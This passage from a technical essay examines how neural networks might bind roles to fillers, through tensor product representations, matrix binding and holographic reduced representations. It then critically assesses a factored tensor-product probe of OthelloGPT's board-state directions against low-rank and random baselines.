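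4. A network could therefore have a node for the first thought and none for the second, so connectionism does not explain why thought is systematic.

They conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thoughts, although a network might still implement a system of symbols.

They illustrate the third step with the inference from "A and B" to "A". A classical machine, which works on strings of symbols, needs only one rule for this, which is to write P whenever a string of the form "P and Q" appears. The rule also covers new strings, however complicated P and Q are. In the network they describe, a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". The second node is not part of the first, even though its label is part of the first node's label, and the network would behave the same way under any other labels. Spreading a node over many units doesn't change this, because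 the individual units need not represent anything.

The same caution applies to directions. The name "D3 is empty" refers to a square and a state, but the vector with that name in OthelloGPT is a list of 512 numbers, none of which has to be specific to D3.

The usual connectionist reply rejects the third step. A node may have no parts, but a pattern of activity across many units can be built from other patterns, and the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky worked out a general way to do this. *Neurocompositional computing* (Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes the idea as separating *what* from *where*. For example, "lock" is on the right in "unlock" and on the left in "lockable". If a network uses the same vector for "lock" in both positions, it can use what it has learned about the word in one position when the word appears in the other.

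*Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma. A network that cannot explain systematicity is an inadequate theory of the mind, and a network that explains it by implementing symbols with parts is no alternative to the symbolic theory. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several models offered as answers, including Smolensky's, and notes that it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge. The second half of the dilemma matters to someone defending connectionism as a rival theory, but not to someone studying a trained model, because finding that the model implements symbols with parts would be a discovery about the model.

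Smolensky and colleagues measured systematicity by training networks to copy sequences of five digits, leaving out every sequence with a 1 in first place, a 2 in second place and so on. To copy the omitted sequences, a network has to handle a digit in a position where it never appeared during training. They trained 100 networks of each of three types. None of the LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, learned to copy every sequence, and they were prone to errors such as swapping two neighbouring digits so that the 4 in 3, 9, 7, 4, 7 moved out of fourth place. About a third of the ordinary transformers copied every sequence correctly, as did more than two thirds of the transformers that explicitly built Smolensky's kind of code. Explicit parts evidently help, but a network can copy every sequence without them. These results would presumably not satisfy Fodor and Pylyshyn, because they wanted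 an architecture that guarantees systematic behaviour and none of the three does.

### One direction for every pair

An obvious repair keeps the sum and changes the list of features. Call a position in a structure, such as the top, a role, and call the item that occupies it a filler. If each role-filler pair has its own direction, the two scenes become

$$p_{\text{top, duck}} + p_{\text{bottom, capybara}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\text{top, capybara}} + p_{\text{bottom, duck}},$$

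which are different unless the directions happen to cancel. Formally, this is still a bag of directions. So it is a little too quick to say that a bag cannot represent who is on top. A bag with one direction per animal can't, but a bag of pair directions can.

Giving each role-filler pair its own direction makes the list longer, since $n$ roles and $m$ fillers form $n \times m$ pairs. The bag for an Othello board therefore holds 192 directions, and a language with ten grammatical slots and 50,000 words would need 500,000. Zhang and McCoy (2026) write in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that the number for natural language "seems hopelessly large".

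This argument is weaker than it sounds as a claim about storage, because directions in superposition don't need a dimension each. Garg and colleagues' bound on the number of dimensions sufficient for linear probes grows with the logarithm of the number of features. Going from 50,000 features to 500,000 raises it by only about a fifth, provided that no more of them are active at once. Learning seems to be the greater difficulty, because a model that stores every pair separately learns nothing about "capybara" as the subject of a sentence from seeing it a thousand times as the object.

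Pair directions also capture only the relation they were designed for. Suppose a picture shows a duck on a capybara and, next to them, a capybara on a duck. All four pairs of animal and position are present, but they would also be present if one stack were two ducks and the other two capybaras. Distinguishing the two pictures requires more specific roles, such as "top of the left stack", and twice as many directions.

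As with the squares of the Othello board, the list doesn't show which pairs belong together. The vectors for "duck on top" and "duck at the bottom" could be unrelated.

Three kinds of evidence could show that a model has more structure than this:

- **Shared parts:** one vector for "duck", reused in every role, and one for "top", reused for every filler, account for all the pair directions with far fewer numbers.
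- **Unseen pairs:** a description fitted to some pairs correctly predicts the directions of others, such as a duck at the bottom when the fitting data had ducks only on top.
- **Matching geometry:** the vectors for the parts are arranged like the things they stand for, so that neighbouring squares on a board have similar role vectors.

All three need a comparison, because many large tables of numbers can be compressed for reasons unrelated to roles and fillers, and a fitting method can produce a tidy geometry by itself. Lee and colleagues therefore compared their Othello results with a generic compression of the linear probes, and with the same method applied to artificial activations made from random pair directions.

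### Tensor product representations

The simplest way to build pair directions from shared parts is to add a role vector and a filler vector. Unfortunately, this brings back the original problem:

$$(\text{top} + \text{duck}) + (\text{bottom} + \text{capybara}) = (\text{top} + \text{capybara}) + (\text{bottom} + \text{duck}).$$

Binding a filler to its role takes an operation other than plain addition. In a 1990 paper, Smolensky used multiplication. His tensor product representation (TPR) multiplies every number in the filler vector $f$ by every number in the role vector $r$. This gives a rectangular table of products, called the outer product and written $f r^\top$. The code for a whole structure is the sum of the outer products for its pairs:

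$$T = \sum_{i} f_{y(i)}\, r_i^\top ,$$

where $y(i)$ is the filler that occupies role $i$.

Let the fillers be duck $= (1, 0)$ and capybara $= (0, 1)$, and let the roles be top $= (1, 0)$ and bottom $= (0.6, 0.8)$. A duck on a capybara is then

$$T = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{duck, top}} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{capybara, bottom}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix},$$

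and a capybara on a duck is

$$T' = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{capybara, top}} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{duck, bottom}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The same four vectors go into both scenes, but the results are different.

Getting a filler back out is called unbinding. To find out who is on top, we need a vector $u_{\text{top}}$ whose dot product is 1 with the role vector for the top and 0 with the one for the bottom. The vector $(1, -0.75)$ works, because $(1)(1) + (0)(-0.75) = 1$ and $(0.6)(1) + (0.8)(-0.75) = 0$. Multiplying $T$ by it keeps the filler on top and cancels the other:

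$$T u_{\text{top}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.75 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \text{duck}.$$

For the bottom, the unbinding vector is $(0, 1.25)$:

$$T u_{\text{bottom}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1.25 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \text{capybara}.$$

Applying the same two vectors to the reversed scene $T'$ gives $(0, 1)$ for the top and $(1, 0)$ for the bottom, so the capybara is now on top.

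The unbinding vectors differ from the role vectors. Multiplying $T$ by the role vector for the top would give $(1, 0.6)$, the duck vector with much of the capybara vector mixed in, because the two role vectors are not at right angles. Similarly, for gender and language, the direction for reading a feature differed from the vector for adding it.

Zhang and McCoy explain that unbinding vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If the role vectors are the columns of a matrix, the unbinding vectors are the rows of its inverse. In this example, a third role such as "middle" could not have an exact unbinding vector, because that vector would have to be at right angles to both top and bottom, and in two dimensions only the zero vector is. Smolensky also described approximate unbinding, which allows more roles but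 introduces some error.

The duck may not be a *part* of the matrix $T$. Fodor and Pylyshyn required the symbols in a larger expression to be physically present in it and to cause what the system does next. But $T$ is also the sum of two other outer products, with the filler $(1, 0.6)$ in the role $(1, 0)$ and the filler $(0, 0.8)$ in the role $(0, 1)$, and nothing in its four numbers favours either reading. Fodor and McLaughlin raised a related objection against Smolensky in 1990. The objection is much weaker if later layers of the network multiply by something like $u_{\text{top}}$, because then the network's own weights pick out the duck. Finding out whether they do requires an experiment on the network.

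### Why a TPR always gives working probes

Unbinding consists of multiplying by fixed numbers and adding, which is all that a linear probe does. To see this, write the rows of each matrix one after the other. A duck on a capybara becomes $(1, 0, 0.6, 0.8)$, and a capybara on a duck becomes $(0.6, 0.8, 1, 0)$. Two probes can then read two of the pairs:

| Probe | Weights | Duck on capybara | Capybara on duck |
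|---|---|---|---|
| Is the duck on top? | $(1, -0.75, 0, 0)$ | 1 | 0 |
| Is the capybara at the bottom? | $(0, 0, 0, 1.25)$ | 1 | 0 |

The weights of each probe are themselves the outer product of a filler vector and an unbinding vector. This works cleanly because the two filler vectors are at right angles. If they were not, one could unbind the role first and then find the nearest filler with the probe from the previous section.

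A network's activation is a list of numbers with no rows and columns, so the TPR hypothesis needs one more step. It says that the activation $h$ is a linear function of the TPR:

$$h = W\,\mathrm{vec}(T) + b ,$$

where $\mathrm{vec}(T)$ is the matrix written out as a list, $W$ is a fixed matrix and $b$ is a constant vector. If $W$ keeps all the TPRs that can occur distinct, along with their weighted sums, some other matrix $W^+$ undoes it. Subtracting $b$, multiplying by $W^+$, unbinding the role and comparing the result with each filler vector are all linear steps, so together they form one linear probe with a constant. Zhang and McCoy build probes for trained networks in this way, without fitting them to any labels.

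$W$ can sometimes be undone even when the TPR is larger than the activation, because the TPRs that actually occur may span only a few dimensions. In one of their recurrent networks, the TPR has 4,096 entries and the activation has 256. The network's inputs have 20 symbols in six positions, which makes 120 pairs. Apart from a few special tokens, the TPRs that occur so span at most 120 dimensions, which can fit in the activation's 256. Zhang and McCoy suspect something similar but say that they have no principled explanation. They had to tune the approximate inverse carefully before it recovered anything useful.

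If a model has the structure of a TPR, linear probes for its pairs should succeed. They should also succeed if the model has only an unstructured list of pair directions, so their success is no reason to prefer a TPR to the list.

### When a TPR adds nothing

One can also start from a set of pair directions and find a TPR that produces them. The trouble is that this is always possible. Suppose that

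- the $n$ role vectors are linearly independent,
- the $m$ filler vectors are linearly independent, and
- the map from the TPR to the activation can be any linear map.

Then a TPR can reproduce any $n \times m$ pair directions whatsoever, including ones chosen at random.

The proof is short. Let $p_{ij}$ be the pair direction for role $i$ and filler $j$, and let $u_i$ be the unbinding vector for role $i$. Since the fillers are independent too, each has a vector $g_j$ of the same kind, with a dot product of 1 with filler $j$ and 0 with all the others. Now define a map from matrices to activations:

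$$M(X) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \big(g_j^\top X\, u_i\big)\; p_{ij}.$$

When $X$ is the outer product $f_k r_l^\top$ of filler $k$ and role $l$, the number in brackets is $(g_j\cdot f_k)(r_l\cdot u_i)$, which is 1 when $i=l$ and $j=k$, and 0 otherwise. So $M$ returns $p_{lk}$. Because $M$ is linear in $X$, it turns the sum of outer products for a scene into the sum of the corresponding pair directions, which is the activation we started with.

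For the duck on the capybara, the four numbers in brackets are 1 for "duck on top", 1 for "capybara at the bottom" and 0 for the other two pairs. The map then adds $p_{\text{top, duck}}$ and $p_{\text{bottom, capybara}}$, whatever those vectors are. All the information about the model is in $M$, and the role and filler vectors only select which vectors to add.

Lee and colleagues note that, with enough dimensions, a TPR probe for Othello is only a reparameterisation of the linear probes, so they base most of their analysis on smaller TPR probes. Zhang and McCoy chose role vectors with more dimensions than there are roles, to make exact unbinding possible, and their filler vectors also have more dimensions than there are fillers. Learned vectors of that size are almost certainly linearly independent. By the proof above, a list of pair directions could then fit the data as well as their TPRs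 do, so the fit is not evidence of shared parts. Their experiments with pairs left out of the fitting data are more informative.

The activations also don't determine the angle between the role vectors, because the proof works for any independent role vectors. We could replace top $= (1, 0)$ and bottom $= (0.6, 0.8)$, which are 53 degrees apart, with $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which are 90 degrees apart, and adjust $M$ to get the same activations from the same model.

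A TPR says something about the model once the vectors are too short to be independent. Suppose we add a goose to the fillers but still allow only two numbers for each. The goose must then be a weighted sum of the other two, for instance

$$\text{goose} = 0.8\,\text{duck} + 0.3\,\text{capybara} = (0.8, 0.3).$$

The vectors $g_j$ no longer exist, so the proof fails. And since $M$ is linear, the pair directions have to satisfy

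$$p_{i,\,\text{goose}} = 0.8\,p_{i,\,\text{duck}} + 0.3\,p_{i,\,\text{capybara}} \qquad\text{for every role } i .$$

The same two weights must fit the top, the bottom and any other role. Arbitrary pair directions would almost never meet this requirement, so a good fit is now evidence.

With the equation, a researcher could also estimate the weights from geese on top and use them to predict the direction for a goose at the bottom before collecting any examples of it. A TPR with independent vectors does not allow this, because $M$ could map the missing outer product to any vector. A fitted TPR of that size will still give an answer for an unseen pair, but the answer depends on which of the equally good maps training happened to produce. A correct answer would be a real finding about the model, because the fit did not guarantee it.

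Relations like the one for the goose also still hold after a change of coordinates, but angles between role or filler vectors can change, so the angles are weaker evidence, even in a compressed TPR. Interpreting them requires knowing what angles the same fitting procedure would produce without the structure in question. Lee and colleagues used artificial activations for this purpose.

With many roles and fillers, sharing parts can considerably reduce how many numbers must be stored. Suppose there are ten roles, 1,000 fillers and activations with 4,096 dimensions. A list of pair directions has $10{,}000 \times 4{,}096$ entries, or about 41 million. A TPR with ten numbers for each role and 50 for each filler has a map with $500 \times 4{,}096$ entries, and the role and filler vectors add about 50,000 more. The total is about 2.1 million, or about a twentieth of the list's size.

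A standard low-rank approximation might achieve some of that saving without roles or fillers, if the 10,000 directions lie close to a space with few dimensions. With 2.1 million numbers, it could cover about 149 dimensions, while the TPR could cover up to 500, but only in the pattern that roles and fillers allow. If the TPR reproduces the probes' outputs much better than a low-rank approximation of the same size does, that pattern is probably the reason.

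### Binding in a vector of fixed length

Wattenberg and Viégas call the outer product "a cheat" because the result is so much bigger than the vectors it combines. Two vectors with 512 numbers each produce a matrix with 262,144. A transformer's residual stream has the same length at every layer, so binding there must use a more compact code.

One option is matrix binding, which represents an ordered pair of vectors as

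$$r = Ax + By .$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are two fixed matrices, one for each role. If $x$ represents the animal on top and $y$ the one at the bottom, swapping the animals changes $r$, as long as $A$ and $B$ differ. The code $r$ has no more dimensions than $x$ or $y$. If $A$ and $B$ are random rotations, the vectors $Av_i$ and $Bv_i$ are all nearly orthogonal, so we can use the dot product $r\cdot Av_i$ to estimate how strongly feature $i$ is present in the animal on top.

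This works badly in two dimensions. Let $A$ leave vectors unchanged and let $B$ turn them by 90 degrees anticlockwise. A capybara on a duck gives $(0,1) + (0,1) = (0,2)$, while a duck on a capybara gives $(1,0) + (-1,0) = (0,0)$. The codes are different, but reading the second for "duck on top" gives 0 when the answer should be 1, because the vector for the capybara at the bottom cancels the vector for the duck on top.

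More dimensions reduce this interference, but it grows with the number of roles. Suppose vectors have 512 numbers and each animal has five active features of strength 1. With two roles, the other nine features typically shift a reading by about 0.13. With six roles, there are 29 other features, and the typical shift is 0.24. Wattenberg and Viégas likewise expect errors to become a problem for long lists.

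Matrix binding is a compressed TPR. The matrix with columns $x$ and $y$ is the TPR with roles $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and matrix binding compresses it by multiplying the first column by $A$ and the second by $B$, then adding the results. "Duck on top" is $A$ times the duck vector and "duck at the bottom" is $B$ times the same vector, so the two pairs share a filler. Smolensky and colleagues point out that many other proposals for binding are also TPRs followed by a linear compression.

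Matrix binding can also represent nested structures, because $x$ or $y$ can itself be the result of an earlier binding. A duck standing on a capybara that stands on a goose is

$$r = A\,\text{duck} + B\,(A\,\text{capybara} + B\,\text{goose}),$$

which still has only 512 numbers. The capybara is multiplied by $BA$, and in general $BA$ is different from $AB$, so every place in the tree gets its own code. An uncompressed TPR would get longer with each level of nesting.

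This scheme resembles what an attention block does when it takes information from another token, multiplies it by a matrix and adds it to the residual stream. Wattenberg and Viégas call the analogy suggestive but not exact. A transformer also applies nonlinear steps, a single attention head's matrices can pass on only part of a vector, and different heads may not write in nearly orthogonal directions. If models do bind in this way, the same feature will appear along several directions, which makes features harder to find with sparse autoencoders.

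A second option, which Tony Plate developed in the 1990s, is the holographic reduced representation. It compresses the outer product of a filler $f$ and a role $r$, both with $d$ numbers, by adding up its entries along diagonals that wrap around at the edges:

$$(f \circledast r)_k = \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} f_i\, r_{(k-i) \bmod d} .$$

This operation is called circular convolution. With $f = (1, 2, 0)$ and $r = (0, 1, 3)$, the outer product has nine entries, and the convolution reduces them to $(6, 1, 5)$. Unlike the outer product, circular convolution gives the same result in either order, so convolving the duck with the capybara would not record which one is on top. We therefore bind each animal to a role and add the results, as in a TPR: duck $\circledast$ top $+$ capybara $\circledast$ bottom. Convolving this sum with a rearranged copy of the role vector for the top gives a noisy version of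 the duck, and comparing that with all the known fillers identifies it.

The table compares the schemes for ten roles and 1,000 fillers, with 512 numbers in each filler vector.

| Scheme | Code for one pair | Dimensions | Recovery of the filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal pair directions | $p_{ij}$ | 10,000 | Exact |
| TPR, 512 numbers per role | $f r^\top$ | 262,144 | Exact |
| TPR, 10 numbers per role | $f r^\top$ | 5,120 | Exact |
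| Matrix binding | $A_i f$ | 512 | Approximate |
| Holographic reduced representation | $f \circledast r$ | 512 | Approximate |

A linear code needs at least 5,120 numbers to return ten arbitrary filler vectors exactly, because ten vectors of 512 numbers contain 5,120 independent numbers. The last two schemes use a tenth as many because they only have to identify which of the 1,000 known fillers is in each role, and a noisy copy is usually enough for that.

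A TPR with only 64 numbers for each role and each filler would fill all 4,096 dimensions of a typical residual stream, so if language models bind roles to fillers this way, they almost certainly use a compressed form. Its parts would be harder to recognise than those in the duck and capybara example. The evidence Wattenberg and Viégas had found by 2024 was mixed, with some signs of tensor products in recurrent networks but largely negative results for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

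## Shared square and colour factors behind the Othello directions

Othello is a convenient place to look for roles and fillers in a transformer, because the 64 squares can serve as roles and "mine", "yours" and "empty" as fillers. Lee and colleagues asked whether a smaller set of vectors, one for each square and one for each colour (counting "empty" as a colour), could generate all 192 directions of the linear probe.

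### A board in the probe weights

Li and colleagues had already found some order in the directions. A probe's weights for a square form a vector, and they plotted each square's vector as a point using principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the few dimensions along which a set of vectors varies most. They then drew lines between neighbouring squares. Probes fitted to the trained models gave a recognisable grid, while those fitted to a network with random weights gave a more jumbled grid that was still not a random scatter.

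Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis at layer 7 with probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty". Two dimensions were now enough to show the board, with rows and columns as roughly straight lines. They take this grid as evidence that the model's internal board has the shape of the real one. They contrast it with an ordinary program, which can store neighbouring squares at unrelated memory addresses and use a rule to work out which ones are adjacent. They did not test whether the model uses the grid, and they accept that the probing method may have produced part of it.

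The labels alone can make two directions look alike. Suppose an activation records only the discs on D4 and E4, along directions $q_{D4}$ and $q_{E4}$ that have length 1 and are at right angles. Each disc counts as 1 if it is mine and −1 if it is yours, both are equally common, and the two discs match 80% of the time. When D4 is mine, E4 averages 0.6, and when D4 is yours, it averages −0.6. The differences of means are then

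$$u_{D4} = 2\,q_{D4} + 1.2\,q_{E4}, \qquad u_{E4} = 1.2\,q_{D4} + 2\,q_{E4},$$

and their cosine similarity is 0.88, although the model stores the two discs at right angles. A trained probe can undo this with enough data, but it may not do so completely. If neighbouring squares tend to be in the same state, a grid could therefore appear without any grid in the model. Li and colleagues themselves suggested that correlations between neighbouring squares might explain the shape.

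The move tokens are another possible source of the directions' arrangement. Beckmann and Queloz cite a 2025 study by Yuan and Søgaard, which found that the embeddings of moves such as "D4" also cluster by position on the board. Nanda and colleagues had found that when a player moves to a square, attention heads in the first layer copy a linear function of that move's embedding to later positions. The copied vector points almost opposite to the probe's "empty" direction for the square, with an average cosine of −0.862 over the 60 playable squares. The "empty" directions could therefore get their arrangement from the embeddings. That would be real structure in the model, but it would not show that the model represents a square's colour with the same parts.

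### A probe made of squares and colours

The TPR probe of Lee and colleagues has three components. Each square $s$ has a vector $r_s$ with $d_r$ numbers, and each colour $c$ has a vector $f_c$ with $d_f$ numbers. A linear map $M$ turns the activation $h$ into a matrix $B$ with $d_r$ rows and $d_f$ columns, which they call the binding matrix. The score for a square and a colour is

$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B f_c, \qquad B = M(h),$$

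and the probe picks the colour with the highest score.

For a small example, let D3 be $(1, 0)$ and D4 be $(0.6, 0.8)$. Let the colours be empty $= (2, 0)$, mine $= (-1, 1)$ and yours $= (-1, -1)$, and suppose the map turns some activation into

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -2 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying by the vector for D3 gives $(1, 0)$, and multiplying by the one for D4 gives $(-1, 1)$. The dot products of these with the colour vectors are the scores:

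| Square | Empty | Mine | Yours |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| D4 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

So D3 is empty and the disc on D4 is mine. The same three colour vectors are used for both squares, and the same matrix $B$ encodes the state of the whole board. Training fits the square vectors, the colour vectors and the map together, using only the labels.

This is still a linear probe, but one with restricted weights. If $m_{k,a}$ is the vector of weights that $M$ uses to compute the entry of $B$ in row $k$ and column $a$, then the direction for square $s$ and colour $c$ is

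$$\tilde w_{s,c} = \sum_{k}\sum_{a} r_{s,k}\, f_{c,a}\, m_{k,a} .$$

In an ordinary linear probe, each of the 192 directions can be any vector. Here each direction must be a mixture of the same vectors $m_{k,a}$, with weights determined by the vector for its square and the vector for its colour. The square vectors read information out of $B$, so they act as unbinding vectors rather than role vectors.

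With 52 numbers for each square and two for each colour, the probe labelled 99% of squares correctly. Lee and colleagues also compared the directions $\tilde w_{s,c}$ with those of separately trained linear probes, after centring both sets. With 64 square dimensions, the two sets matched almost perfectly, and with 56 dimensions the cosine similarities were still high. Interventions on the board with the TPR probe, like those with linear probes, left almost no errors in the predicted moves.

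The interventions confirm that the directions affect the model's behaviour, but they provide little evidence about the directions' square and colour parts. A vector close to a linear probe's direction should have nearly the same effect when added to an activation, whether or not it was built from a square vector and a colour vector.

### How much the probe compresses

A TPR with enough dimensions can reproduce any set of pair directions, so this probe restricts the directions only where it has too few dimensions. It has enough for colours, because only two differences between a square's three scores matter, as in the erasure test in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, and two numbers per colour can produce any pair of differences.

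Lee and colleagues found that one axis of the colour vectors separates "empty" from the two kinds of disc, and the other separates "mine" from "yours". This arrangement is sensible, but the probe could make the same predictions with a different one. The three colour vectors form a triangle in a plane, and a linear change of coordinates with a shift can turn any triangle into any other. The map can compensate for the change of coordinates, and the shift cancels in the softmax.

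A second version of the probe replaces $r_s$ with a vector $u_i$ for the square's row and a vector $v_j$ for its column, and the map produces a three-dimensional block of numbers. With eight dimensions for rows, eight for columns and two for colours, the block has $8 \times 8 \times 2 = 128$ entries. That is exactly the number of free differences on a board of 64 squares, so this version compresses nothing. The probe had a dimension for each row, and the row vectors it learned were almost at right angles to one another, so the vector for row 1 was no more similar to that for row 2 than to that for row 8.

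The only substantial reduction in the main probe is from 64 square dimensions to 52, so the 64 square vectors must satisfy 12 independent equations, each setting a weighted sum of those vectors to zero. For each colour, the same weights must also make the sum of the square-colour pair directions zero. Arbitrary pair directions would not satisfy such equations exactly.

They could still come close. Lee and colleagues do not give the following estimate, but it takes only a little algebra. The hardest case to compress is 64 directions of equal length, all at right angles. The best approximation with 56 dimensions keeps 56/64 of their total squared length, and the typical cosine between an original direction and its approximation is $\sqrt{56/64}$, or 0.94. With 52 dimensions it is 0.90. A mildly compressed version of the linear directions is therefore nearly guaranteed to be highly similar to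 them, whether or not they have shared parts.

Accuracy is no better as evidence of shared factors, because a TPR probe also reached 99% on artificial activations built without them. In this control experiment, Lee and colleagues gave every pair of square and colour a random vector and made an activation for each board by adding up the 64 vectors that applied. Each activation was therefore a bag of pair directions, and the vectors for "D3 is empty" and "D3 is mine" had nothing in common. A probe has to give the right colour the highest score but doesn't have to reproduce the activation, so it can tolerate the small errors that the missing dimensions cause.

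### Shared parts or simply low rank

A matrix has low rank if all its rows are weighted sums of a few vectors. If the matrix of 192 directions had low rank, it could be compressed without using any information about squares or colours. Lee and colleagues tested this with a truncated singular value decomposition (SVD), which replaces a matrix with the closest one of a chosen rank. At rank 80, the truncated linear probe had about as many parameters as the TPR probe but labelled only 85% of squares correctly. It needed rank 120, with 50% more parameters, to reach 99%. They conclude that the TPR probe captures structure beyond low rank.

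Some counts in the table are not in the paper but follow from the sizes of the matrices. The "free numbers" count excludes every choice that cannot affect a prediction.

| Probe | Numbers stored | Free numbers | Dimensions it can span | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98,304 | 65,536 | 128 | About 99% |
| TPR, 52 square dimensions | 56,582 | 53,872 | 104 | 99% |
| Truncated SVD, rank 80 | 56,320 | 44,800 | 80 | 85% |
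| Truncated SVD, rank 120 | 84,480 | 62,400 | 120 | 99% |

The linear probe stores $192 \times 512$ numbers, but only $128 \times 512$ are independent because each square has two free differences. The TPR probe uses 58% as many numbers as the linear probe stores, or 86% of the independent count. Any model that multiplies two fitted matrices also stores redundant numbers, because inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between them leaves the product unchanged.

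With both corrections, a general low-rank probe with as many free parameters as the TPR probe would have rank 99, not 80. The TPR probe can span 104 dimensions, so the two probes would be much more closely matched than in the comparison that Lee and colleagues report. The accuracy at rank 99 is presumably between 85% and 99%.

The truncated probe also had a disadvantage unrelated to structure. The TPR probe learned its weights within its limits, but the truncated probe was cut down by SVD after training and never retrained. *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, explains that truncation minimises the error in the weights but not in the outputs they produce.

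Suppose a probe multiplies one coordinate of the activation by 3 and another by 1, and the first coordinate typically varies by 0.1 while the second varies by 10. Truncating the probe to rank 1 keeps the weight of 3, which changes the scores by only about 0.3, and discards the weight of 1, which changes them by about 10. Multiplying each weight by its coordinate's typical variation before truncating would keep the weight of 1 instead.

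Training can do better still. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports that maps trained on the task clearly outperformed SVD maps of the same rank when joining neural networks with linear maps of rank 4, 8 or 16. OthelloGPT's probes may add another problem, since a vector common to a square's three directions has no effect on the probabilities. The truncation will use some of its 80 dimensions on such vectors unless they are removed first.

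A low-rank probe trained directly on the board labels would resolve most of this uncertainty, but the paper's appendices do not include one. They cover accuracy by layer, the uncompressed probes and the training settings.

Both compressions are low-rank, so the contrast between "structured" and "low-rank" is less sharp than it seems. The linear probe's weights can be arranged as a matrix with 64 rows and 1,024 columns, where each row holds one square's two free differences side by side. A TPR probe with 52 square dimensions is exactly a rank-52 factorisation of a matrix of this shape. The factorisation needs $52 \times (64 + 1{,}024) = 56{,}576$ numbers, and the colour vectors account for the other six. The TPR probe differs from the other compression in keeping each square's two differences together.

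One could test whether this grouping matters by scrambling it. For instance, the row for D3 could combine the difference between "empty" and "occupied" on D3 with the difference between "mine" and "yours" on F7. If the scrambled probe also reached 99% with 52 dimensions, the saving would have nothing to do with squares. Another control would give each difference its own set of 52-dimensional square vectors. That would take 59,904 numbers, so sharing the square vectors saves less than 6%. Neither control needs much computation, and both would test the idea of shared parts more directly than rank 80 does.

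### The geometry of the square vectors

The arrangement of the square vectors is better evidence, because Lee and colleagues used two baselines to measure how much of it arises without the model. The random-coding baseline is the probe trained on sums of random vectors. Its activations contain no board geometry, but they encode boards from real games, so any tendency of neighbouring squares to match remains. The other baseline removes that tendency too, by choosing the state of every square independently at random. Any board-like pattern it produces must come from the form of the probe and the way it was trained. This baseline also reached 99% on boards generated this way.

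Lee and colleagues also tested whether neighbouring squares have similar vectors. For each square, they took as many of the most similar square vectors as the square has neighbours on the board (three in a corner, five on an edge and eight elsewhere) and counted how many belonged to true neighbours. Over all squares, about 60% did, and most of the others shared a row, column or diagonal with the square. If squares were chosen at random, about 11% would be true neighbours, and only about 37% would be neighbours or share a line. Both baselines returned many more unrelated squares than the probe for OthelloGPT.

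In the other test, Lee and colleagues took all 2,016 pairs of squares and predicted the cosine similarity of each pair's vectors from the average over all pairs the same number of columns and rows apart. D3 and E5, for example, are one of 84 pairs that are one column and two rows apart. The predictions explained 54% of the variation in similarity for OthelloGPT ($R^2$ = 0.54), 24% for random coding and 3% for random boards. Squares close together on the same row, column or diagonal had the most similar vectors.

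Pure noise would give the lowest of these values. Fitting one average to each of the 63 possible combinations of gaps explains about 62/2,015, or 3%, of the variation in 2,016 unrelated numbers. So the form of the probe alone produces no detectable board. Realistic boards raise the figure to 0.24 even when the activations are meaningless, which supports Li and colleagues' suspicion about correlated neighbours. Only the rise from 0.24 to 0.54 depends on OthelloGPT.

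Two doubts remain about that part. As Lee and colleagues point out, the map can compensate for a change in the square vectors, so the probe's predictions do not determine the cosines on which both tests depend. The baselines are a partial answer, since any preference of the training procedure should affect them too. A stricter test would use a quantity that such changes leave alone. If $R$ is the matrix with the square vectors as rows, one such quantity is

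$$P = R\,(R^\top R)^{-1} R^\top ,$$

which has one entry for each pair of squares and stays the same when any invertible matrix multiplies $R$ from the right. One could ask whether its entries follow the gaps on the board.

It is also unclear how much of the geometry is new. The PCA plots had shown a grid in the linear directions before anyone factorised them, and Baldwin had found that the directions for A1 and B2 overlap. The random vectors in the baseline are nearly at right angles, so any similarity between neighbouring directions in OthelloGPT would raise OthelloGPT's score above the baseline's. The geometry tests do not include the linear probes. If the linear probes' directions also scored about 0.54, the TPR probe would have only summarised a known pattern.

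The geometry is still a good reason to reject the most extreme version of the bag, in which the 192 directions are unrelated, because the directions for neighbouring squares are related in a way that the labels and the fitting method do not fully explain. The geometry does not establish whether this relation comes from one vector per square, reused for every colour.

### Parts of the probe or parts of the model

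Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT computes tensor products or that it has separate subspaces for squares and colours, and they leave the link between the factors and the model's mechanisms to future work. Their experiments show that the directions can be written in a factored form. This is compatible with their suggestion that directions are projections of a richer structure, but also with a model that has only the directions.

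Besides the heads that copy move embeddings, Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. These heads hint at a mechanism. If each kind passes the embedding of D3, $e_{D3}$, through its own matrix, the first kind writes $A_{\text{mine}}\,e_{D3}$ to the residual stream and the second writes $A_{\text{yours}}\,e_{D3}$. This is matrix binding, with one vector for the square and one matrix for each colour. It would record who played on a square, not who owns the disc now, so later layers would still have to account for captures, and they might do so without reusing the square's vector. Still, it shows how a transformer could come to share square vectors without anything resembling an explicit tensor product.

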